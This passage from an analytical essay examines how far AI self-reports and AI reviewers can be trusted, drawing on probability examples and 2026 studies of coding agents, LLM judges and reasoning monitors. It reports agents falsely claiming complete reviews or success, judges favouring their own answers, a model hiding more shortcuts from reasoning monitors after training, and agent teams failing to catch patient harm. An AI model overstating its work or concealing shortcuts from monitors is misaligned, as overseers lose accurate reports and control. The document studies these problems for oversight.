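A's claim to be always right eliminates half of the guessers, however many there are. But the value of his word on other subjects depends on how likely he is to be a guesser. If nearly everyone on the island guesses, his view of the weather is almost worthless.

The 2013 draft of Barnett's paper reverses this inequality, as his own example shows. Carol's *q* is ½, which is above 1/3, and her source's statement about himself is the weaker report. The draft also says the effect starts to help a source at an expected reliability of 5/6. The crossover is at 2/3, and the effect helps below it.

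The crossover is nearly the same for less extreme sources. The AI code reviewer, for example, is equally likely to be 95% reliable or no better than a coin flip. If it reports that it is the 95% kind, the developer should be about 66% confident that it is, whereas she should be 72.5% confident in a neutral report on something else. The self-report is stronger evidence than the neutral report only if she starts out less than about 34% confident that she has the good reviewer.

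The slip in the draft doesn't undermine Barnett's main point that the strength and direction of the effect depend on the mix of sources. He calls it a confounding factor rather than a sign of vicious circularity. If self-reference itself were at fault, adding more guessers should not turn that fault into an advantage.

### What coding agents report about their own work

Carol's example assumes that A is as reliable about himself as about everyone else. Barnett sets aside the possibility that a source judges itself too favorably, as people often do. Researchers have begun to measure this bias in AI systems, although much of the evidence concerns how a system judges its own work rather than its general reliability.

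Something like the selection effect also applies to reports on work. An agent can misreport a failure only by overstating the result, so if most attempts fail, most errors will be flattering, even if the agent is just as likely to understate a success.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with their logs, their files and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. In all nine, the coding agent claimed to have completed the task, and no report in which an agent admitted partial failure was contradicted. This is weaker evidence of self-flattery than it may seem, because the best builder of new agents averaged only 19.1 points out of 100, so there were few successes for an agent to understate.

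A better test looks only at unfinished work and measures how often agents admit that it is unfinished. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within what each model could process at once, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

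In 774 of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, admitted the gap in 152, and didn't mention it in 213. If the agents had chosen at random between claiming and denying full coverage, they would have admitted the gap in about half of the 561 runs where they made an explicit statement. They admitted it in only 27%, so guessing alone doesn't explain how much their reports leaned towards the flattering answer.

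Models differed in how they reported incomplete runs. In these runs, GPT-5.6-luna claimed full coverage 44 times and reported a gap 3 times, while Grok-4.6 claimed full coverage 8 times, reported a gap 20 times, and did not mention the gap 54 times. Even if every complete run had ended with a claim of full coverage, fewer than half of those claims would have been true across all runs (366 of 775).

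Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but a user who read their reports would have known to look further.

These rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in coding work in general. They come from five scenarios that the researchers designed to make thorough review difficult, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look successful, since a grader who sees only the final report may prefer a claim of complete coverage to an honest admission that coverage was incomplete. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims that its model o3 made about its own actions.

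Even an accurate self-report can be weak evidence. An agent may truthfully report that the tests it wrote have passed, but a user wants to know whether the software works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents add features to a program in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed hidden tests of the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, far below the 2 that Carol got from a man who might have been guessing. A pass on the agent's own tests was even weaker evidence when the previous stage had failed, and only 24.5% of such stages passed the hidden tests.

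*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides evidence for the same conclusion. In first attempts by ten models, 59% of the failed submissions followed a clean run of the agent's local tests. This figure alone doesn't show that the tests were useless, because successful submissions may have followed clean runs even more often.

### Models that grade their own answers

A model's claims that it has finished a task are hard to compare with its claims about other models' work, because the tasks differ. Grading allows a cleaner comparison, since researchers can test whether the model that wrote an answer ranks it higher than other models rank the same answer.

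In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

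A model may rank its own answer first simply because that answer is the best, so its ranking should be compared with other models' rankings of the same answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked them highest, and Opus placed them only 0.97 places higher than the others did. The Qwen model ranked its own answers above few competing answers, but still higher than the other models ranked them.

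The effect was about the same when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it shrank by only 0.09 places when they revealed who had written each answer. So the effect didn't require telling the models which answer was theirs. Ansari and colleagues suggest that a model may prefer its own style or the kinds of evidence it usually uses. The effect could also come from repeated errors. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will write that it is safe, then rank that answer highly for the same reason. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show which rankings were closer to the truth.

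Scores were less consistent than rankings. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other models scored them, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher than other models did. This can happen when a model grades every answer strictly but takes more points off other models' answers than off its own.

Results from other studies differ on how general the tendency is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer, and three showed no clear preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not reveal the author. When they hid who had made each selection and controlled for quality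 and strictness, the preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

Labels therefore mattered a great deal in one experiment and hardly at all in another, perhaps because the tasks were very different. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favour their own output more strongly when they correctly identify it as theirs, especially on coding problems. It also finds some self-preference among texts equally predictable to the judge, so familiarity with the wording probably doesn't fully explain the bias.

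### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader who takes this text as an account of how the model reached its answer is relying on a self-report. Developers check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it is most useful if a model that takes an improper shortcut also writes that it did.

Google described an accident that weakened this connection in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, Google had mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall alone could easily have passed for an improvement in behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

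The selection effect can't explain this result. That effect arises because an unreliable source can be wrong about its reliability in only one way, whereas here training changed how often the model disclosed what it did. The accident also shows that a self-report may become less informative after more training, even if a developer has checked it.

Even when written reasoning reflects how a model works, it may not help people judge the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that analysed code for security flaws. Suppressing a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with the written step of identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step reflected part of the process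 behind the answer.

Three other models then received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and graded the analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their grades matched human labels 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have matched by always choosing the most common label.

In their other experiment, Li and colleagues paired factual questions with hints attributed to an authority. A monitoring model could detect when a hint had changed the answer, but so could a simple rule that used only the final answer. Seven attempts to find a compact internal cause failed, so the monitor's success did not show that the written reasoning was accurate. The researchers conclude that separate tests are needed to show that reasoning is faithful and that it helps a monitor.

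### Reports of inner states

Reports of experience are the hardest self-reports to check. Petruzella thinks people dismiss them too quickly, and his argument is in effect an objection to any narrow ban based on subject matter alone.

People often dismiss a chatbot's statement "I find this problem interesting" as only a repetition of patterns from its training text. Petruzella points out that the chatbot also learned the date of the Battle of Hastings from that text, and nobody dismisses the date for that reason. People also set aside a model's claim to have feelings as a product of training, but accept its denial, which training could have produced just as easily.

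He calls this problem the credibility trap. If developers train a model to deny that it is conscious, claim that it is, or express uncertainty, its answer becomes suspect. Google's accident is a small measured example of a related problem, since training changed what a model wrote about its behaviour without improving the behaviour.

The best objection is that a model's reports about history can be traced back to evidence, unlike its reports about its own experience. Historians examined evidence and wrote books, and models learned from the books. The training text also describes experiences, but they are human ones, so a model can't learn from them about any states of its own.

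Petruzella replies that people accept each other's reports of pain without any such account of how the reports are produced. He also thinks people trust models about history mainly because they can check the answers, not because anyone has traced how the model arrived at them. A critic might answer that people are biologically alike, which gives each person a reason to think others feel pain as she does. Petruzella grants this some force but asks which biological similarities matter and whether something non-biological could share them. As for denials of experience, he mentions people with depersonalisation disorder, who sincerely report having no real inner life although they plainly have experiences.

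The broad ban explains much of the difference in treatment without a special rule for self-reports. A user who has checked a model's answers to a thousand history questions has verified it only for history, which tells her little about its reports of experience. An incredulist may therefore believe its date for the Battle of Hastings but decline to believe that it finds the battle interesting. She must also decline to believe it if it denies finding the battle interesting. This fits Petruzella's position fairly well, because he asks people to assess reports of inner states even-handedly and doesn't claim that they should believe them.

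His criticism is stronger against someone who has never checked the model on any subject and believes its output about history but not about itself. That person needs a reason to treat the two differently. The selection effect isn't one, because it concerns claims to be reliable and has no obvious bearing on claims to be interested.

Some self-reports can be checked, such as a model's statement that a question is beyond its abilities. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. Some of the questions had no definite answer. The models could answer, report that the question was defective, or report that it was too hard for them. On factual questions, all 18 were better at recognising defective questions than at recognising their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 on defective questions and 29 on its own limits, using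 a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

On reasoning problems, however, six of the 18 models were better at recognising their own limits. One large Qwen model scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits in its ordinary version and zero in the version trained to reason at length. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained this way may treat every problem as solvable, and so attribute their failures to the question. These results are too uneven to support a general rule about how well models report on themselves.

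### Whether self-favouring supports the narrow ban

A source's tendency to favour itself is another reason to doubt what it says about itself. Suppose Carol learns that guessers on her island like to boast, and that 90% of them claim to be always right. The likelihood ratio of A's claim is now 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, so her confidence in it should be about 53%. The selection effect had already lowered the figure from 75% to 67%, and the boasting lowers it from 67% to 53%. If every guesser boasted, she would learn nothing from A's claim and should stay at 50%.

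But this reason does not support a ban on everything a source reports about itself. Even if other guessers boast, someone who admits to guessing is still telling the truth. A developer usually has good reason to believe an agent that reports it could not finish the job, and less reason to believe one that reports success. The evidence from Wang and colleagues and from Smyth and colleagues is stronger support for discounting only favorable self-reports than for the narrow ban.

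The discount must also depend on the model and the task, because some judges mark their own answers down. A credulist can accept the discount and keep her view by treating a model's record of overrating itself as a reason for doubt that cancels her default trust. An incredulist needs no new rule, because she was already unwilling to believe the model without evidence. Both object that the model tends to be wrong in a particular direction, which could equally be true of its reports on other things. For example, a reviewer that approves nearly every patch has the same kind of defect when it reports on another model's work.

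Self-favouring also does not show that agents deserve trust when they report on the outside world. The narrow ban would still let a credulist trust those reports. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 42 gave an unsupported cause for a problem or a false rule about how some software behaves. In one case, an agent said a message was missing because the tool never prints it during a trial run, but the user produced a trial run in which the tool had printed it.

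## When one model checks another model's work

The narrow ban stops a developer from relying on a coding agent's claim that its own patch works. She can still rely on a second model's claim that the patch works, because the second model is not reporting on itself. Under the broad ban, she also needs independent evidence that the second model is reliable.

### The case for an exemption

A reviewer's verdict deserves more trust than a self-report for two reasons. The first is that the reviewer isn't vouching for itself, so the selection effect doesn't apply. On Carol's island, that effect is why A's praise of B deserved 75% confidence and his praise of himself only 67%.

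A reviewer that had no part in writing the patch should also be free of the bias models show toward their own work. Models tend to overstate their own success and often rank their own answers above other models' answers.

Both points remove a reason for extra doubt without giving the developer a reason to believe the verdict. The 75% came from assuming that half the islanders are always right and that the rest are no worse than chance. On Alice's island, where everyone is always right or always wrong, A's word about B gives her no evidence about B. The reviewer's approval is still an unverified report, and an incredulist will treat it like any other. A credulist may accept it only if she can defend trusting language models by default.

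When a reviewer accepts the author's account of a patch, its approval partly repeats the self-report that the narrow ban was meant to exclude. Many changes come with a description by whoever made them, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where review agents relied on misleading descriptions or code comments. The agents spent most of their turns reading and searching the code, and the best one ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

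### How often AI reviewers catch mistakes

The same study measured how many bugs review agents find. The researchers collected 1,800 past code changes that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed, and gave them to the agents without mentioning the bugs. On the 1,000 open-source changes, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings 71.9% of the time. With Opus 4.6, which is five months older, the figure was 47.7%. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on the other 800 changes, which came from two large private codebases where fewer bugs were visible in the change itself. Because every change contained a bug, the results do not show how often agents raise false alarms about sound code.

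*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for older models and simpler review programs. The best systems tested found about a third of 174 known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A developer who assessed that product by how sensible its comments looked would have badly overrated it.

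Reviewing code over several rounds of discussion and revision is even harder. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), the best model scored just over 0.55 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed defects and false reports.

Researchers often use another model to grade review systems, and those judges need checking too. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers classify 60 review comments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 71.7% of them. The experts did not agree closely with each other either. When three models judged the same comments, they mostly agreed about which review systems were better but not about how good they were. Each of the nine systems got its highest usefulness rating from GPT-5.4 and its lowest from DeepSeek V4 Flash. So a judge's comparison of two systems can be fairly reliable even when the scores it gives them are not.

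A rejection can be good evidence if the reviewer can point to a failed test. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* used model-written tests that failed on the original code, as a test for the bug should. Rejecting a patch because such a test still failed was correct 82% of the time, but accepting a patch because the test passed was correct only 30% of the time, since one test covers little of what a program does.

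### The checker's checker

A developer who doubts her reviewer could ask a third model whether the reviewer is reliable. But she has no evidence that the third model is reliable either, so she might ask a fourth. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls these "infinite monitoring chains" and considers them inevitable when nobody knows the right answers or wants to trust the experts.

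In the running example, where the reviewer is equally likely to be 95% reliable or a coin flipper, a longer chain helps a little. Suppose a checker, which is also equally likely to be either kind, reports that the reviewer is the 95% kind, and that their errors are independent. The developer should be 72.5% confident in that report, which raises the reviewer's expected reliability from 72.5% to about 83%. If a third model reports that the checker is the 95% kind, the reviewer's expected reliability rises to 87%, and a fourth model vouching for the third raises it to 89%. It never passes 91%, however many models she adds.

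These gains depend on the assumption that no model in the chain is worse than chance. If each model were as likely to be always wrong as always right, a chain of any length would leave her at 50%.

An incredulist can stop the chain of checks at her own perception, memory and reasoning, because Barnett's demand for prior justification covers only external sources. The developer can therefore end the chain by running a test and reading the result, or by comparing the patch with what the customer asked for, but not by adding another model she knows nothing about.

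She might instead rely on two models that each report that the other is reliable. Read literally, the narrow ban allows this, since neither model reports on itself. But if she trusts A because of B, and B because of A, then her trust in A depends on A's own report. A defender of the narrow ban has to extend it to cover what a source says about itself through another source. The broad ban already covers this case, because she has verified neither model.

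Barnett's islands can show how much evidence two sources provide by vouching for each other, though using them this way is an inference. Suppose A and B each tell Carol that the other is always right. They were certain to say this if both are always right, and had a 25% chance of saying it if both guess. If only one guesses, the other would have said so. Carol should therefore raise her confidence that both are always right from 25% to 80%. Their vouching for each other is better evidence than A's praise of himself.

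One man's praise for another is good evidence on Alice's island only because guessers there often contradict each other. If every guesser praised whomever he was asked about, Alice would learn that A and B are the same sort but not which sort, and her confidence in A would stay at 50%. Two men who are always wrong would also vouch for each other. Similarly, two models that share a mistaken idea of what makes a patch correct would each judge the other's verdicts accurate.

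### Two reviewers instead of one

A more common precaution is to have two models review the same patch. Suppose each is equally likely to be 95% reliable or a coin flipper, and their errors are independent. If the patch works, the chance that both approve it is 0.725², or about 53%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.275², or about 8%. For a patch that had an even chance of working, the developer's confidence after two approvals should therefore be

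0.725² / (0.725² + 0.275²) ≈ 87%.

One approval would have left her at 72.5%. A second model that vouched for the first without looking at the patch would have raised that to only 83%.

She also learns about the reviewers from whether they agree. Two good reviewers agree about 90% of the time, while a pair that includes a coin flipper agrees half the time. If they agree once, the chance that a given reviewer is good rises from 50% to about 58%. If they disagree instead, it falls to about 37%, and her opinion of the patch returns to where it started.

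If the reviewers always err together, the second approval adds nothing. The patch stays at 72.5% and each reviewer stays at 50%, because the developer has in effect consulted one reviewer twice. Most real pairs probably fall between this case and full independence. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, two approvals would raise the patch to about 80%.

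This reasoning depends on the reviewers' errors being independent, which is easy to assume without evidence. Suppose the reviewers agree on ten patches in a row. If their errors are independent, the developer should be about 99% confident that both reviewers are good, although nobody has checked the patches. But suppose she had initially given a 10% chance that both are right only half the time and make the same mistakes, so that they always agree. After ten agreements, that probability would be about 54%, and further agreements would raise it. Counting agreements as successes would then be much like Roxanne's reading of her gauge.

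### Errors that models share

*Correlated errors* are errors that two sources tend to make on the same items. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, stresses that independence is a property of a pair of sources, not of either one alone. A reviewer might be independent of one coding agent but share the blind spots of another.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure this. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the author makes a certain kind of mistake on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a mistake gets past both is

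average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the author are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose a coding agent makes a mistake in 10% of its patches, and a reviewer misses 20% of mistakes that somebody else planted. If the agent's mistakes and the reviewer's misses were independent, 2% of the agent's patches would contain a mistake that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer instead misses half of this agent's own mistakes, 5% of the patches do, and Ghanem's ratio of actual to expected escapes is 2.5.

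Different vendors' models may still share training text, so using a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem's hypothesis, not yet directly tested, is that models that write, defend and attack software will all fail together.

In the benchmark of 1,800 changes, Yang and colleagues separated the bugs human reviewers had caught from those they had missed. The Opus 5 agent missed 20.4% of the open-source bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those that people had missed. This is some evidence that human and machine reviewers find some of the same bugs hard to catch, though the two groups of bugs may differ in other ways.

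*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern among models. The researchers had models judge patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 software issues. The judges were much more likely to accept a failed patch if few other agents had solved the same issue.

**Panels of judges.** *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a large panel gains from its size. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

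The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters. For *k* judges with average correlation *φ*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

For this panel, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would not raise it above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

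Some of these questions were ambiguous, which could make any group of judges look alike. But on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth fewer than three independent voters. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli didn't test code review, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Several of the models are also now old.

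*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studied the most dangerous kind of shared error, in which every judge accepts a false claim. Zhou and Lin took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made 300 false claims by changing a number and another 300 by changing a name. Three small open models then judged the claims from memory.

To exclude claims that were too hard, the researchers counted unanimous errors only on claims that a stronger model had correctly rejected. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with altered numbers, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They unanimously accepted only 3.1% of those with altered names, but that was 18 times the expected rate. When the same judges received a trusted reference text for each claim, they made no unanimous errors on either set. A panel with two larger models, each of about 70 billion parameters,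 also unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims when it had no reference texts.

Correlated errors make a second opinion less valuable, but it can still help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same missile-defence specification, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. This time coding agents wrote the programs, and 48 of them passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if errors were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

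The researchers then combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. The gain is large, but every program had already passed 200 tests against a reference version, so these were not unverified sources.

### When a team checks less than one agent would

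Adding reviewers can also change how carefully each agent works. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight coders running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

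Teams of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running on the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted the results on one task from the results on the other.

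The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did notice. When the researchers statistically controlled for these three behaviours, the average difference between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. The link was much weaker on the news task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded the behaviours, so this explanation depends on one model's reports about others.

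Peer review by a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, let that coder change any part of it, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

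The two-reviewer calculation assumes that each reviewer is as reliable alongside another reviewer as alone. These results give some reason to doubt that, although Srinivasan and colleagues measured the quality of the finished program rather than the accuracy of individual reviews.

### What disagreement can prove

When two reviewers disagree, a developer can work out the minimum number of mistakes they made between them, even without an answer key. Suppose they judge the same 100 patches and give opposite verdicts on 30. Each patch either works or doesn't, so exactly one reviewer is wrong about each of those 30. Together they made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one of them made 15 or more and was at most 85% accurate. If the developer requires 90% accuracy, she knows that at least one reviewer falls short, though she doesn't know which.

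Corrada-Emmanuel turns this reasoning into a general alarm that also works when there are more than two possible verdicts. A program goes through every possible composition of the answer key, such as 40 working patches and 60 broken ones, and checks whether judges who all meet the required standard could have produced the observed verdicts. The alarm sounds if they could not have done so under any composition. It never sounds falsely, as long as the questions have right answers.

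The worked example in Corrada-Emmanuel's paper contains a mistake. GPT-4 and a group of human graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. GPT-4 chose these 5, 10 and 10 times, and the human graders 4, 18 and 3 times. The paper states that no answer key would make both graders right more than half the time in all three categories. But a key with 5 firsts, 15 seconds and 5 ties could, even given which items they disagreed about. GPT-4 could then have got 5, 10 and 5 of them right, and the human graders 3, 14 and 3. The alarm should therefore not have gone off, although both graders fell below the standard on the real key. The mistake does not invalidate the general method, but the example also illustrates that a silent alarm does not show that the graders are good.

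Agreement between the two reviewers doesn't show how often they are right. If they give the same verdict on all 100 patches, they may both have been right every time, wrong every time or anything in between. A rule that sends only disputed items for a closer check will therefore miss every shared error. When Zhou and Lin tried such a rule on claims with altered numbers, the panel still accepted 20.1% of them, the same share it had accepted unanimously.

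Statistical methods can get more out of a panel's verdicts by adding assumptions. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to judges whose comparisons fit well into a single ranking that the whole panel supports. This weighting predicted human ratings better than a plain average did. But a judge can fit the panel's ranking because it shares the panel's bias.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates how risky each verdict is, partly by checking whether it changes when the answers appear in a different order. On five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 19% to 37% of the time. Among the half of the verdicts that the method rated safest, 6% to 24% were wrong. The ratings would help a developer decide which verdicts to check first, but she would need correct answers to measure the error rate.

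### Measuring a judge with human labels

A fairly small number of human-checked answers can turn an unverified judge into a measured one. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a method based on two samples, a small one that people have labelled and a large one that only the judge has labelled. Applied to a code reviewer, with invented numbers, the basic calculation goes like this:

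1. The developer picks 100 patches at random from the kind the reviewer will see, and people work out which of them are sound. Suppose 70 are sound and 30 are broken.
2. She runs the reviewer on the same 100 patches without giving it the answers. It approves 63 of the sound ones (90%) and 15 of the broken ones (50%).
3. She lets it judge 1,000 new patches from the same source, and it approves 780.
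4. If *s* is the share of sound patches, the share it approves should be 0.9*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*). Setting this equal to 0.78 gives *s* = 0.7, so about 700 of the new patches are sound, not 780.
5. About 630 of the 780 approvals are then correct, or 81%. Of the 220 rejections, about 150 are correct, or 68%.

The developer now has independent evidence about the reviewer, so neither ban stops her from trusting it as far as the figures support. The chain of checkers ends with the people who labelled the 100 patches.

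Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With only 30 broken patches, the reviewer's true rate of approving them could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Step 4 would then give a share of sound patches from 79% down to 48%. The 100 human labels alone give a narrower range, about 60% to 78%, so by this method the reviewer's 1,000 verdicts add nothing useful. Feng and colleagues work out how good a judge must be to improve on the human labels alone.

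The method is meant to certify that a system's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 25% broken patches. This reviewer rejects 50% of broken patches and 10% of sound ones, so at the limit it would reject 0.5 × 25% + 0.1 × 75%, or 20%, of all patches. But both rates are estimates, and the method requires a safety margin. To keep the risk of a wrong certification at about 5%, the system could be certified only if the reviewer rejected fewer than about 14% of the 1,000 patches. More human labels would shrink the margin.

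*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes another method for when labels are scarce. The method uses the labelled sample to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the combination within those ranges that best fits both samples. This lowered the average squared error of the estimates by up to about 9%, but it introduces some bias if a range is wrong.

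### When the measurement stops holding

The calculation assumes that the labelled patches and the new ones come from the same source. If only 40% of the new patches were sound, an approval would be right about 55% of the time instead of 81%, even if the reviewer behaved as before.

The reviewer's error rates can also change when the kind of error changes. Zhou and Lin first tested their panel on false claims that contradicted themselves, and it accepted about 1% of them. When they switched to claims with altered numbers, it accepted 43%. Someone who had measured the panel only on the first set would not have known about the increase unless they labelled some of the new claims.

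Replacing the coding agent can have a similar effect. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* kept the judges the same and varied the agents' ability. The more issues an agent could solve, the more readily the judges accepted its failed patches. The average rank correlation was 0.819, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but that rate rose more slowly, so they became worse at telling good patches from bad. A developer who measured her reviewer on last year's agent and then upgraded would probably overestimate how well the reviewer catches the new agent's mistakes.

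The human labels can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues started with 90 patches that two sets of tests had sorted into 60 wrong and 30 correct. They rechecked every label against written rules, checking whether the failing test covered something the original request required and whether the patch behaved like the official fix. Three patches labelled correct were wrong, because they failed on inputs that no test had tried, and eight labelled wrong were acceptable. These 11 errors in 90 labels are enough to noticeably change a reviewer's measured accuracy.

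## Acting on a report without trusting its source

Both bans restrict only what a developer believes, so even under the stricter one she may act on a report she does not believe. People do the same when they check for a fire even though burnt toast probably set off the smoke alarm. Whether a report should change what she does depends on how likely it is to be true and how bad each possible mistake would be.

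### An alarm that nobody should believe

Suppose 5% of the patches a team receives are harmful. A harmful patch costs the team 100 if it goes live, and a human inspection costs 8 and always finds the harm. Without a report, installing a patch without inspecting it costs 5 on average, so inspection isn't worthwhile. Inspection becomes worthwhile once the probability of harm passes 8%.

The team now adds the AI reviewer that is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or to flip coins, which gives it an expected reliability of 72.5%. If it raises an alarm, the probability of harm becomes

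(0.725 × 0.05) / (0.725 × 0.05 + 0.275 × 0.95) ≈ 12%.

Installing the patch without inspection now has an expected loss of about 12, compared with 8 for inspecting it, so the developer should inspect it. She should not believe the alarm, because the patch is still about 88% likely to be harmless. If the report instead clears the patch, the probability of harm falls to about 2%, and she installs it, as she would have without the report.

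For 1,000 patches, inspecting only the flagged ones would cost 2,380, and the 14 or so harmful patches that slipped through would cost another 1,375. The total would be 3,755, compared with 5,000 for installing everything and 8,000 for inspecting everything. But that total is an average over the two kinds of reviewer. It would be 1,010 with the good kind and 6,500 with the coin flipper, which is worse than having no reviewer.

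The team would soon find out which kind of reviewer it had, because the good reviewer flags about one patch in ten and the coin flipper flags half of them. Inspection would also show that half of the good reviewer's alarms are real, compared with 5% of the coin flipper's. The first alarm should lower the developer's probability that she has the good reviewer from 50% to 16%, because coin flippers raise so many more alarms, but she should still inspect the patch.

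### Clearances that replace a check

In that example a clearance changes nothing, because the team wasn't going to inspect. If the patches instead go into a payment system, where a harmful one costs 1,000, the team would inspect every patch by default. A clearance from the unchecked reviewer leaves a 2% chance of harm, an expected loss of about 20, so the team should still inspect. It could skip the inspection only if the reviewer's expected reliability were at least 87%, or 98.5% if the harm cost 10,000. In the original example, an alarm would have justified an inspection if the expected reliability were at least 62%.

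Clearances can be worth acting on as well as alarms. If 10% of patches were harmful and each harmful patch cost 100, inspecting every patch would be only barely worthwhile, and a clearance from a reviewer with an expected reliability of 57% would be reason enough to skip inspecting that patch.

A reviewer's clearance calls for more caution than its alarm when the clearance replaces a check, because the developer may have misjudged the reviewer. The inspection that follows an alarm shows whether the alarm was right, and a false alarm wastes only that inspection. A false clearance can let the full harm through. A team that stops inspecting cleared patches won't learn whether its clearances were right until something breaks, so a reviewer that missed every backdoor could look perfect for years.

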